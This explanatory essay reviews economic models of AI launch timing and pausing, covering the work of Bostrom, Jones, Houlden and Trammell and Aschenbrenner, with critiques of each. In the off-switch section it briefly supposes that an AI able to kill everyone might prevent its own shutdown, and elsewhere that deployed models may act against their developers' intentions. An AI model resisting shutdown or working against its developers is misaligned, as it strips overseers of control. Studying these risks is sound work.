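So far, a year of life counts the same whenever it comes and however good it is. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time, starting with discounting.

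At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years of life people can expect after a successful launch are worth about 33 years, and the 40 years they have without superintelligence are worth about 18. A successful launch is then less than twice as good as no launch, instead of 35 times as good, so people have less reason to risk a launch. If research achieves nothing, never launching becomes the best choice at any launch risk above 44 percent.

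People may also expect a much better life after the launch, so Bostrom next counts each year of that life as worth two or ten of today's. The table shows the effect when the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. The waits come from Bostrom's tables, and the break-even levels follow from his formulas.

| What counts | Best wait from 50% risk | Break-even level at 2.5% mortality | Break-even level at 0.76% mortality |
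|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 9.4 years | 19% | 6% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% | 5% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% | 16% |
| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% | 24% |

As in Binder's model, discounting on its own lengthens the best wait, but it shortens the wait if life after the launch is twice as good. In that second case, with a starting risk of 50 percent, Bostrom's tables show the best wait falling from 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent to 6.7 years at 3 percent and 5.7 years at 5 percent.

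The current death rate also makes less difference when people are impatient and expect a much better life. At a death rate of 0.76 percent, the break-even level rises from 6 to 16 percent if life after the launch is twice as good. Most of the loss from waiting then comes from postponing the improvement for everyone, rather than from the deaths.

This effect has a limit. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the break-even level would only reach 34 percent with Bostrom's mortality and a 3 percent discount rate. A better life after the launch makes it more important to survive the launch, and safety research raises the chance of surviving. Someone who expects superintelligence to make life extremely good should still wait if the launch risk is 50 percent and falling by 10 percent a year.

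When research is slow, these choices about value can determine whether it is best to launch immediately or wait decades. With a launch risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately if only length of life counts. Adding a 3 percent discount rate changes that to a wait of 29 years, and then assuming that life after the launch is twice as good changes it back to an immediate launch. These choices matter much less when progress is fast. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years with or without discounting, and 3.2 years with both discounting and life twice as good after the launch.

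Some of the longest waits in Bostrom's table are odd results for a model of present people's interests. With a 3 percent discount rate and a launch risk of 80 percent that falls by 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 612 years. Everyone the model counts would be dead by then, so for them this is the same as never launching.

### When extra years are worth less

Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. A calculation based on average years of life cannot explain this, because the average is the same whether or not they take the flip. Bostrom therefore adds a version in which each additional year is worth less than the one before. In his middle setting, which he takes from studies of how people value length of life, doubling a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is clearly a bad bet.

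This makes people more cautious about launching. With a 3 percent discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years in Bostrom's middle setting if the risk starts at 50 percent. If it starts at 20 percent, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 1.1 years. In the most cautious setting he tries, these waits are 9.0 and 1.9 years. But people still accept considerable danger. After the 8.4-year wait, they launch at a risk of about 21 percent.

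### Priority to the worse off

Individual break-even levels can be far from the average. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the break-even level is about 48 percent for someone in their eighties who has a 10 percent chance of dying within the year, and zero for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The 20-year-old already has the low mortality that Bostrom expects after the launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year for safety research, unless they are impatient for a better life.

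Bostrom expects people who are old, sick, poor or miserable to prefer an earlier launch. The old and the sick may not live to see a later one, and people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. Many ethical views give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, and on such views the best launch date is earlier. Bostrom notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is so much lower.

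He gives no figures for this effect, but a simple calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose a government gives double weight to the people who will die during the next year. With the current death rate and progress of 10 percent a year, the break-even level then rises from about 6 percent to about 12 percent.

The opposite conclusion follows if a life is complete at about 70, so that further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. A launch then offers old people extra years of little value, and it endangers young people who have not yet reached 70. Anyone who gives priority to the young for this reason would accept much longer delays.

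Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives even in poor health, but weaker evidence about the value of a thousand extra years, which nobody has experienced.

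### The dispute over counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores everyone who might live in the future, even though Bostrom's earlier work made their interests central to the debate about extinction. Bostrom says openly that he has left them out. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom argue for speed and then disown the argument by saying he was only working out what one ethical view implies. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now while postponing the one that includes future generations, which may come too late.

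In reply to similar criticism from readers, Bostrom says he does not think the person-affecting view is correct overall. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethics, and that what each part implies is worth working out. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for people today than on protecting later generations, and they leave those generations large debts.

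One reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, hardly any politician would call this acceptable. Yet on the person-affecting view, strictly applied, the end of humanity would not be a loss in itself. The reader also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

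Another reader doubted that people care much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates, the slow response to climate change, and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This evidence suggests that most people care far more about their own families than about later generations. But they may still give later generations some weight, and even a little may be enough to change the result.

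Another reader recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people maximize their own life expectancy by waiting 8 months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years. If they give up a tenth of that, they can wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 more years. The longer wait cuts the launch risk by about two-thirds, from 19 percent after 8 months to about 6 percent after 11 years.

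Waiting slightly past the best launch date barely changes life expectancy, because the years people gain from a safer launch almost offset the years they lose to additional deaths. A person who cares mostly about present people, but a little about humanity's future, should therefore accept a considerably longer wait than Bostrom's tables suggest. This does not hold if research is making no progress, because waiting then adds no safety.

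### Children, parents and consent

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that a count of healthy years leaves out many things existing people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. People now alive have these preferences, so even a person-affecting view should include them.

Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences. Concern for children favors a later launch, he says, because children have more years ahead of them. But people also love their parents and grandparents, who may die soon, so he thinks the two concerns might roughly cancel out. He suggests that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and adds that most people already find much of their technology mysterious. The wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which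 he has set aside.

His answer about families is reasonable if people care equally in both directions. The last part of his reply is harder to accept, because if existing people want humanity to continue, a model that omits this desire doesn't fully account for their interests, whatever one thinks about people who do not exist yet. The recalculation above suggests that including it could add years to the wait.

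Haggstrom thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a large risk of death on people on the grounds that they are confused about what is good for them. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

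Kulveit also points out, about Bostrom's comparison with surgery, that a patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas in the model a social planner picks the date. Bostrom answers that a patient may still want an analysis of the risks before deciding, and that one can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the break-even level ranges from zero for some people to nearly 50 percent for others, so many people would have good reason to refuse the date that is best on average.

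### A gamble for everyone or certain death for most

In a footnote, Bostrom lets the launch risk stand for the expected share of the population that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. A reader pointed out that, in the go-or-never model, this makes a 97 percent chance that everyone dies exactly as bad as killing 97 percent of people for certain to give the other 3 percent very long lives. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is even worse, because in the second the surviving 3 percent could have descendants.

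Bostrom replies that he never called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The figure only marks the point where a launch stops raising life expectancy, and his later versions include considerations that the simplest one omits. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. Finally, the certain deaths during a delay would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, and many people object to such inequality even when everyone started with the same chance.

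As the reader pointed out, his first reply does not remove the problem, because the later versions also end in a launch at some level of risk. In the example with a 50 percent risk and progress of 5 percent a year, people launch when the risk is still 32 percent. The matching deal would kill about a third of the population to extend the lives of the rest.

The appeal to equality is also weak here, because a failed gamble produces equality only by killing the people who would have survived the other deal. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is more promising, but developers who launch a system with a known risk of killing everyone are doing more than allowing deaths. The model still adds up years of life and ignores how people lose them. For this reason alone, many people would want a much lower launch risk than the break-even level.

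### Would superintelligence deliver long lives?

All of these results assume that a successful launch gives everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. One reader suspected that Bostrom had chosen this number to get interesting tables, since a million or a billion years would favor an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary, but says that even a billion years would not have this effect in the fuller versions of his model, which include discounting and diminishing value.

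An infinite lifespan would not have this effect in the basic model either. With progress of 10 percent a year and his mortality figures, it raises the break-even level only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. Shorter lifespans change the level more. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even level would fall to about 6 percent, even with mortality at 2.5 percent.

Other readers doubted that the benefits would reach everyone, because rich people or powerful countries might keep the treatments for themselves, or the treatments might spread slowly. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from AI systems just short of AGI to be slow to reduce deaths, because they need clinical trials and then have to reach people worldwide.

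These two doubts affect the case for a pause very differently. If the treatments reach everyone, but only ten years after the launch, the break-even level stays at about 18.5 percent under the same assumptions as before. This is because a one-year pause still postpones the treatments by a year.

Unequal access can change the result much more. If only a tenth of people ever got the treatments and everyone else lived as long as they do now, the break-even level would fall to about 15 percent. If only one in a hundred got them, it would be 5 percent, and if only a few thousand billionaires did, it would be practically zero. A short delay leads to many deaths among people alive today only if many of them would otherwise have received the treatments.

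Another criticism is that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence, although he says that this could make the best launch date considerably later. He considers a case in which mortality falls before the launch, but in his main tables he assumes that it does not. Some readers also proposed cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, people who die during a pause might still benefit from superintelligence.

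Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or research on aging would make a longer wait better for existing people. He thinks current cryonics methods have at least a decent chance of preserving people successfully, but hardly anyone uses them. Research on aging would meet less resistance, though it has been slow so far. AI might speed it up before anyone builds superintelligence, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early.

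## Weighing economic growth against a yearly risk of extinction

Advanced AI could make people richer as well as longer-lived. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction the extra income would justify. In his model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year the AI runs, it has the same chance of killing everyone. A planner who weighs everyone's interests equally chooses how many years to run it before switching it off for good.

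Let *g* be the growth rate with AI, *δ* the hazard rate while it runs, and *T* the number of years it runs. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and consumption per person rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all of the growth and all of the risk arrive at once, after which survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. If *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counting as zero, the planner maximizes

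W(T) = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where *N* is the population and *ρ* the discount rate. Neither affects the best running time. A larger population or a more patient planner makes growth more valuable, but makes extinction worse in the same proportion.

Running the AI a little longer costs δu(c) per year in expected lives lost. The gain is g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner should keep going as long as the gain is larger, which means that

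g/δ > v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The quantity *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 per remaining year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so Jones sets *v* at 6 today.

At a hazard rate, or yearly risk of extinction, of 1 percent, another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent, but the risk is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. At 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, which exceeds the gain, so the planner should never switch the AI on. The break-even rate is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year. Jones says that his hazard rates are made up, but the published estimates fall on both sides of this level. A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, averages about 1.05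 percent a year. The AI Futures Project's example averages about 92 percent a year, and only growth above 550 percent a year would justify that risk.

### How quickly extra income loses value

People care less about additional income the more they already have. Economists use a number called curvature, written *γ*, to describe how quickly its value falls. If someone's consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much to them as before when *γ* is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth as much when it is 3. Bostrom applies the same idea to time when he assumes that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before.

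Jones uses the formula u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln(c) when *γ* is 1. He chooses the constant *ū* so that *v* is 6 today in every case. The next table shows the value of a year of life at different levels of consumption.

| Consumption | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| Ten times today's | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.495 |
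| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

At a curvature above 1, the value of a year of life has an upper limit. Even infinite consumption would make a year only a sixth better than it is today at a curvature of 2, and a twelfth better at 3. Losing the year would take away its full value of 6. As people get richer, they therefore gain less from further growth and lose more if extinction occurs.

Curvature determines when to stop the AI, but not whether to start it, because *v* is 6 today in all three cases. With 10 percent growth and a hazard rate of 1 percent, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

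| Curvature | Best running time | Consumption afterwards | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 98% |

A planner whose utility function has a curvature of 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make survivors 55 times richer, while one with a curvature of 2 accepts only a 4 percent chance.

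A lower hazard rate can lead the planner to run the AI for so much longer that the total risk of extinction rises. At a hazard rate of 0.5 percent and a curvature of 1, the best running time is 140 years, with a 50 percent total risk of extinction. At a curvature of 2, halving the hazard rate lengthens the best running time from 4.5 to 11 years but raises the total risk only from about 4 to 5 percent.

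### Growth and longer lives

Jones also has a second model, in which the AI carries a single launch risk and then runs forever. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. The planner chooses between launching now and never launching. If *U* stands for total welfare, launching is better as long as the launch risk is below

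p* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

He calculates this cutoff for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent and for one that delivers infinite consumption immediately. For each, he considers a version that leaves the death rate unchanged and one that halves it, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
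|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points. Infinite consumption raises the value of a year from 6 to 7, so a launch risk of one in seven would cancel the gain if people would otherwise stay at today's living standards. Ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain without the risk, which halves the cutoff to 7.1 percent.

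Halving the death rate has a much larger effect because extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer. An AI that might kill people but also cures fatal diseases changes how long they can expect to live in both directions. In this model, the lower death rate makes the future worth about a third more, enough to offset a 25 percent launch risk even if nobody's income rises. If AI cut mortality to 1 in 1,400 a year, as Bostrom assumes, the cutoff at a curvature of 2 would be about 50 percent.

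Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers the discount rate in the version with infinite consumption and a curvature of 2. The cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI only makes people richer, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations live longer too.

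The 91 percent figure depends on a questionable assumption about population. Birth rates stay the same in the model, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives an example with a fixed number of births each year, where doubling life expectancy doubles the population only because each person lives twice as long. This justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, which is still very high.

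*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a planner who does not discount the future. If humanity would otherwise never go extinct, its future has infinite value, and no amount of growth can make up for ending it. This reasoning fails if humanity faces a constant background risk, as in Binder's model, because its expected future is then finite even without AI.

### From now or never to now or later

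Jones's cutoffs, like Bostrom's 97 percent, are only for choosing between launching AI and never launching it. He acknowledges that delaying AI may be best while safety work lowers the risk, and says his calculations apply once the risk cannot fall any further.

His second model can also show when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose that the launch risk falls at a safety rate of 10 percent, as in Binder's example. At a curvature of 2, an AI that brings 10 percent growth and halves the death rate is worth 458 if it succeeds, on a scale where a year of ordinary life today is worth 6. Waiting a year then has three effects:

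- If the launch would have succeeded, postponing it costs about 3.
- If it would have failed, people at least live one more year, which is worth 6.
- Safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk, which is worth about 46 times that risk.

The gains outweigh the cost when the launch risk is above about 5 percent. The same calculation gives the other break-even levels in the table.

| Curvature | Cutoff for launching rather than never, growth only | Break-even level for waiting, growth only | Cutoff for launching rather than never, death rate halved | Break-even level for waiting, death rate halved |
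|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 6% | 57% | 9% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 1.6% | 29% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 27% | 5% |

At a curvature of 2 and a launch risk of 20 percent, the planner should delay an AI that halves the death rate, even though launching it is much better than never having AI. Each year of research removes far more risk than is needed to justify the delay. Curvature affects the decision to wait less than it affects the original cutoffs. If AI only raises growth, the cutoff for launching rather than never launching is 18 times as high at a curvature near 1 as at 3, while the break-even level for waiting is about six times as high.

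### Houlden's model of a pause

Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the first model, in which the planner can switch the AI off. He lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs.

Economic growth without AI weakens the case for running AI, even before the model includes a pause. With a curvature close to 1, 10 percent growth with AI and a hazard rate of 1 percent, including 2 percent ordinary growth reduces the best running time from 37 to 15 years. AI then adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction destroys a future that would have become richer anyway. In another case, the planner no longer runs the AI at all.

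Houlden then considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30 percent growth. Safety work during the pause lowers the hazard rate from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent a year. He finds that the pause raises welfare only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.27 percent more valuable, but in others it lowers the future's value by around 0.4 percent, which he attributes to delayed growth.

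Losses of that size are hard to reconcile with the assumptions he describes. With a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, the planner would run the AI for about 2.4 years without a pause, which makes the future only 1.2 percent more valuable than never running it. A six-month pause would reduce the future's value by about 0.05 percent by delaying that gain, but lowering the hazard rate to 0.9 percent would add about 0.25 percent, for a net gain of roughly 0.2 percent. High curvature makes the safety gain smaller, because the planner runs the AI for less time, but it also makes the growth less valuable, so less is lost by postponing it.

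When Houlden lets the planner choose the length of the pause, the hazard rate falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In two of his examples, a 5-year pause lowers the rate from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 percent. He originally concluded that a pause of any length was worthwhile only with fast safety progress and either low curvature or a low discount rate. In August 2025, he reported that an error in the code for these results had sometimes made it settle on a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code recommends some pauses that the original missed, so his original conditions were too strict.

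He adds that a pause should come with investment in safety research, which raises the question of whether the same money could make AI safer without a pause.

### When money can replace delay

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. In his main version, he counts only those people's own lives. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person. He also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

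The best level of spending satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where *s* is the share of GDP that goes to safety. Here *δ* is a one-time extinction risk instead of a yearly hazard rate, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, which is about 180. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If *η* is only 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, which justifies spending nearly 2 percent of GDP.

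In his main example, the extinction risk is 1 percent without any spending, and the danger comes after ten years. Money can remove at most half of this risk. Spending an amount equal to a full year's GDP would halve the removable part, so after *T* years the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(sT).

The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and at least 1 percent was justified in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the other third, the best choice was almost always to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

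Money and time are interchangeable in the formula. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years makes AI as safe as spending 10 percent for one year, and a delay without spending doesn't make it any safer. Extra time also adds little if society spends the best amount. With 20 years instead of 10, people would spend 10.2 percent of GDP a year and reduce the risk to 0.62 percent, only 0.05 percentage points lower than with 10 years. One more year of spending 15.8 percent of GDP would reduce the risk by less than 0.02 percentage points. On the person-affecting view, a year's delay would have to reduce it by roughly 0.7 points to make up for the deaths.

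This is a good argument for paying for safety research before asking for a pause, if money can speed up the research. Money is a poor substitute for time when each experiment depends on the results of the last, or when there are too few qualified researchers to hire. The model also leaves a 0.5 percent risk that money cannot remove. A delay would help reduce it if researchers mainly need time, but not if the problem has no solution. Jones does not distinguish between these possibilities.

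The economist Danial Lashkari, in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questions whether spending on safety and slowing AI are separate choices, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. He puts total AI investment at around 1 percent of American GDP and spending on climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent. Safety research could hardly absorb 15.8 percent of GDP within a few years, so some of the sacrifice that the model recommends might have to come from slower growth. In slides from August 2025, Jones lists slowing down and investing in safety research as a possible strategy. He also suggests a smaller budget of a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year.

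### The value of life and the shape of utility

The results depend heavily on how much people value their lives. If a year of life is worth three times consumption instead of six, the break-even hazard rate in the first model doubles to 3.3 percent a year. If it is worth nine times consumption, the rate falls to 1.1 percent.

The acceptable hazard rate also varies with income. At a curvature of 2, someone with half of average American consumption would accept up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth, while someone with twice the average would accept only 0.8 percent. Jones therefore expects poor people to be more willing to gamble on AI. But at the same curvature, his formula implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, and at a curvature of 3 the threshold is about $11,000. This is absurd, because billions of people live on less and clearly want to stay alive.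 The formula may be reasonable for Americans with typical incomes, but a planner cannot use it to decide what risk is acceptable for the world.

Some evidence also suggests that curvature is lower than Jones prefers. In the studies Lashkari cites, people with 10 percent more income value their lives 5 to 10 percent more. This implies a curvature between about 0.3 and 0.8. At a curvature of 2, the difference would be more than 20 percent.

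Low curvature leads the planner to accept very large risks. With a curvature of 0.5 and 10 percent growth, the planner does best to keep the AI running forever if the hazard rate is below 5 percent a year. Extinction is then certain in the long run, but survivors' consumption grows so fast that expected welfare keeps rising. Jones finds a similar result unappealing, in which any chance of infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction when curvature is 1 or less. The studies compare people within today's range of incomes, so they are weak evidence about how much better life would be with 55 times as much money.

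Houlden also mentions Philip Trammell's argument that new products could raise the upper limit on the value of life over time. Someone with unlimited wealth today can live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because they can buy medicines that did not exist then. If AI invents things that make life better in entirely new ways, growth would justify more risk than the tables indicate, even with a curvature of 2 or 3.

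### A constant risk and a reliable off switch

The first model assumes that the danger is constant while the AI runs and ends when the planner switches it off. The second puts all of the danger at the launch. This difference can reverse the advice. With 10 percent growth and a single launch risk of 1 percent, the planner should launch the AI and run it forever at all three curvatures. If the risk is instead 1 percent every year, the planner should switch it off after 2.4 to 40 years.

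The off switch is an assumption very favorable to launching the AI. In the model, people keep all the extra income after they shut the AI down, although in practice much of the economy might depend on it by then. An AI capable of killing everyone might also prevent anyone from shutting it down. If shutdown is impossible, the planner cannot count on stopping once people are rich enough, and has to decide before the launch whether the whole future with AI is worth the risk.

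In the model, a single planner also controls all AI. In reality, a country that switches off its own systems remains exposed to everyone else's. If its own AI causes only a quarter of the danger, but stopping would lose it all of the extra growth, the worldwide hazard rate at which it breaks even rises from 1.7 to 6.7 percent a year. The country might therefore keep running its AI when a planner for the whole world would stop. Companies have even less reason to stop, because most of the people they endanger are not their owners or customers. In his slides, Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax would make companies pay for some of the danger and help reduce it.

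## Danger that builds with time and danger that comes with each advance

In Jones's models, the danger from AI either builds over the years it runs or comes when it is launched. AI development could involve both kinds of danger, and slowing it down affects each differently.

State hazard is danger that builds up for as long as a system of a given capability exists. A faulty gas boiler poses this kind of danger, because each night a family sleeps in the house adds to the risk. Step hazard is danger that comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. It is like the danger of crossing three roads on the way to a shop, since a pedestrian has to cross all three whether the walk takes ten minutes or an hour.

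Gan takes the distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The longer an AI model stays in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model is a dangerous step because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave.

Let *F* be the capability of the best system, rising from 0 to 1 over some period of development. Let *h*(*F*) be the state hazard per month at that capability, and *k*(*F*) the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The cumulative hazard over the whole period is

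H = ∫ h(F) × (dt/dF) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

Here dt/dF is the time developers spend at each level of capability. Slower development makes it larger, which raises the first integral. The second integral has no time term, so it is the same at any speed.

For example, suppose existing systems carry a hazard of 0.01 a month at every level, and the advances to the final system carry a total hazard of 0.10. If development takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.28, or a 24 percent probability of catastrophe. If it takes 30 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.40, or 33 percent, and all of the increase comes from state hazard.

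A pause stops step hazard, the danger that comes with each advance, while it lasts, but the remaining steps still lie ahead. State hazard, the danger that builds with time, continues during the pause. If nobody learns anything during the pause and development then resumes exactly as before, the pause can only add danger.

### The argument for going faster

Two economists, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe. Their simplest model has four premises:

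1. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level includes dangerous technologies, such as methods for engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as vaccines.
2. Technology keeps advancing, so the world eventually passes through every level.
3. Acceleration brings all technologies forward together. It changes how long the world spends at each level, but not how dangerous the level is.
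4. At high levels of technology, the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough to give humanity some chance of surviving indefinitely.

If *A* is the level of technology and *δ*(*A*) the hazard rate there, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA.

This is the state-hazard integral from above, extended to all technology and all future time. If the world moves through the dangerous levels twice as fast, it accumulates half as much danger there. The hazard rate may rise in the near term because the dangerous levels arrive sooner, but they also end sooner. If the fourth premise is false, humanity eventually dies out anyway, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference.

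Stopping all progress is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate then stays where it is forever. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.

A short delay is much less harmful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world in which the hazard rate today is about 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and halting all technology for one year would lower it by less than 0.07 points. Aschenbrenner had warned in an earlier draft that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future, but a one-year halt does little harm in the later simulation. The harm from waiting depends on the hazard rate today, not on how dangerous later technology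 will be.

### How policy and step hazard change the result

The simplest model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Thorstad has criticized other writers for assuming, without much argument, that it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption to make technology safer. As in Jones's models, people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, and they have more to lose from extinction. The hazard rate rises with technology while people are poor, then falls as they spend more on safety.

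The paper calls this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that first grows and then shrinks as countries get richer. When risk follows this curve, growth lowers the total risk by shortening the dangerous period and by making people willing to pay for safety sooner. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the curvature of utility is above 1. At lower curvature, people value further consumption so much that even the best policy leaves enough danger to make an eventual catastrophe certain.

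This result assumes that safety policy responds to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so that the danger of any given technology falls to a quarter when (1 + t) doubles, where *t* is the time from the start. If technology grows more slowly than (1 + t), safety improves fast enough that humanity may survive. If it grows faster, the cumulative hazard becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero. Many supporters of a pause see AI this way. They think safety research needs a certain amount of time and that capabilities are advancing too fast to allow it.

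Step hazard, the danger that comes with each advance, also weakens the argument for speed. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some exponent. If the exponent is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year but halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. Doubling the speed reduces the total by 29 percent if the exponent is one half, and doubles it if the exponent is 2.

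With the best safety policy, faster progress can lower total risk even at exponents well above 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the limit stays at 1 for about another 25 years, until people start making sacrifices for safety, and then rises to 5. The limit is higher then partly because one safety measure can cover many simultaneous experiments, as when officials monitor wastewater for new diseases. They acknowledge that other measures, such as safety equipment for each laboratory, don't work this way.

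In a revised version published in December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may easily be high. They object that earlier studies treat stagnation as perfectly safe even though the world already has some dangerous technologies.

### What the argument does not cover

Most proposals for an AI pause don't satisfy the third premise. A halt in frontier AI development would hold back one technology while work on vaccines, disease monitoring and AI safety continued. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that delaying dangerous technologies and supporting protective ones may well reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology. Their argument would apply to a frontier AI pause only if the pause held back protective technologies about as much as dangerous ones.

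They also say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies, because strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safer in their model. If governments respond badly to the danger, faster progress may increase it. Optimal policy is a strong assumption for AI, because the companies and countries that choose the speed of development bear only part of the risk.

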